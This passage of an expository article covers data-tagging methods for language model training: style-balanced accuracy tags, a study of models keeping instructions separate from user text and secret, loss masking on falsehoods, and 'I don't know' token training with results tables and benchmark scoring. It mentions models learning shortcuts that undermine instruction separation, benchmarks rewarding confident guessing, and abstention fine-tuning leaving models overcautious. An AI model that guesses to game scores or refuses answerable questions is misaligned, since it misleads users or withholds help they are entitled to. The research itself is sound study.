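A model that used only style would predict the accuracy tag correctly 80 percent of the time. If the developer rewrote 150 of the polished accurate documents in plain language and polished 150 of the plain inaccurate ones, each combination of style and accuracy would have 250 documents, and style would predict the tag no better than chance. The model could then connect the tag only with accuracy or with some other feature that the rewriting had missed.

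A similar change worked for another kind of tag. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned a model to follow text marked as instructions and only process text marked as user input. The model seemed to learn this, but its output hardly changed when they swapped the two texts. It had learned to recognize types of task instead of the markers. After they added swapped examples to the training data, its success rate at keeping its instructions secret rose from 33 to 96 percent in one test. They then found that the model relied on a different shortcut, how close a text was to the beginning of the prompt. Balancing one feature may therefore expose another that also needs balancing.

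Training on polished falsehoods could also lead the model to believe them, since models fine-tuned on false claims usually came to believe them despite warnings. It is safer to use misconceptions that the rest of the training data clearly refutes, and to add example questions with the right answers. A developer could also put the accuracy verdict after the text and compute the loss only on the verdict, so that the model learns to recognize the falsehood without being trained to write it. This may reduce the benefit. In a small-scale test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a model trained with loss on the comments but not on the harmful documents followed its written values little better than an ordinary model did.

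Tagging the places where writers admit ignorance would teach a model how people word such admissions. To learn when to make them, it needs labels based on its own knowledge. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, did this with a special token that the model itself writes in place of an answer. Whenever the model's first choice is wrong, a share λ of the training target moves from the correct next token to the "I don't know" token:

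λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most likely token))

Suppose the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 of being the capital of Australia and Canberra 0.3. Then λ, the share of the training target assigned to "I don't know", is 0.25, and the other 75 percent goes to Canberra. When the model's first choice is right, λ is zero, and an extra penalty discourages the "I don't know" token.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, this way on 1 billion tokens of ordinary text. The figures below are calculated from the precision and recall they report on two sets of factual questions. One of the sets, PopQA, contains many obscure questions.

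| Questions and model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0% |
| TriviaQA, with the new token | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| PopQA, original model | 35.5% | 64.5% | 0% |
| PopQA, with the new token | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |

On TriviaQA, the model gave far fewer wrong answers without giving fewer right ones. On PopQA, it also withheld many answers that the original model got right. Much of the information needed to decide when to withhold an answer was already in the original model's probabilities. If the original model had declined to answer whenever its confidence was low, it would have cut wrong answers on PopQA to about 11 percent while giving as many right ones as the model with the new token. In the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, the share of right answers collapsed.

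Later training can teach the same habit. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" in reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. However, *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that fine-tuning models to decline questions can leave them too cautious or still inventing answers.

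None of this will help if developers choose their tags by scores that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so if a model is 60 percent sure, its expected score from guessing is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3 points. On an ordinary benchmark, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.6 points, and a tag that made the model sound confident would look like an improvement.
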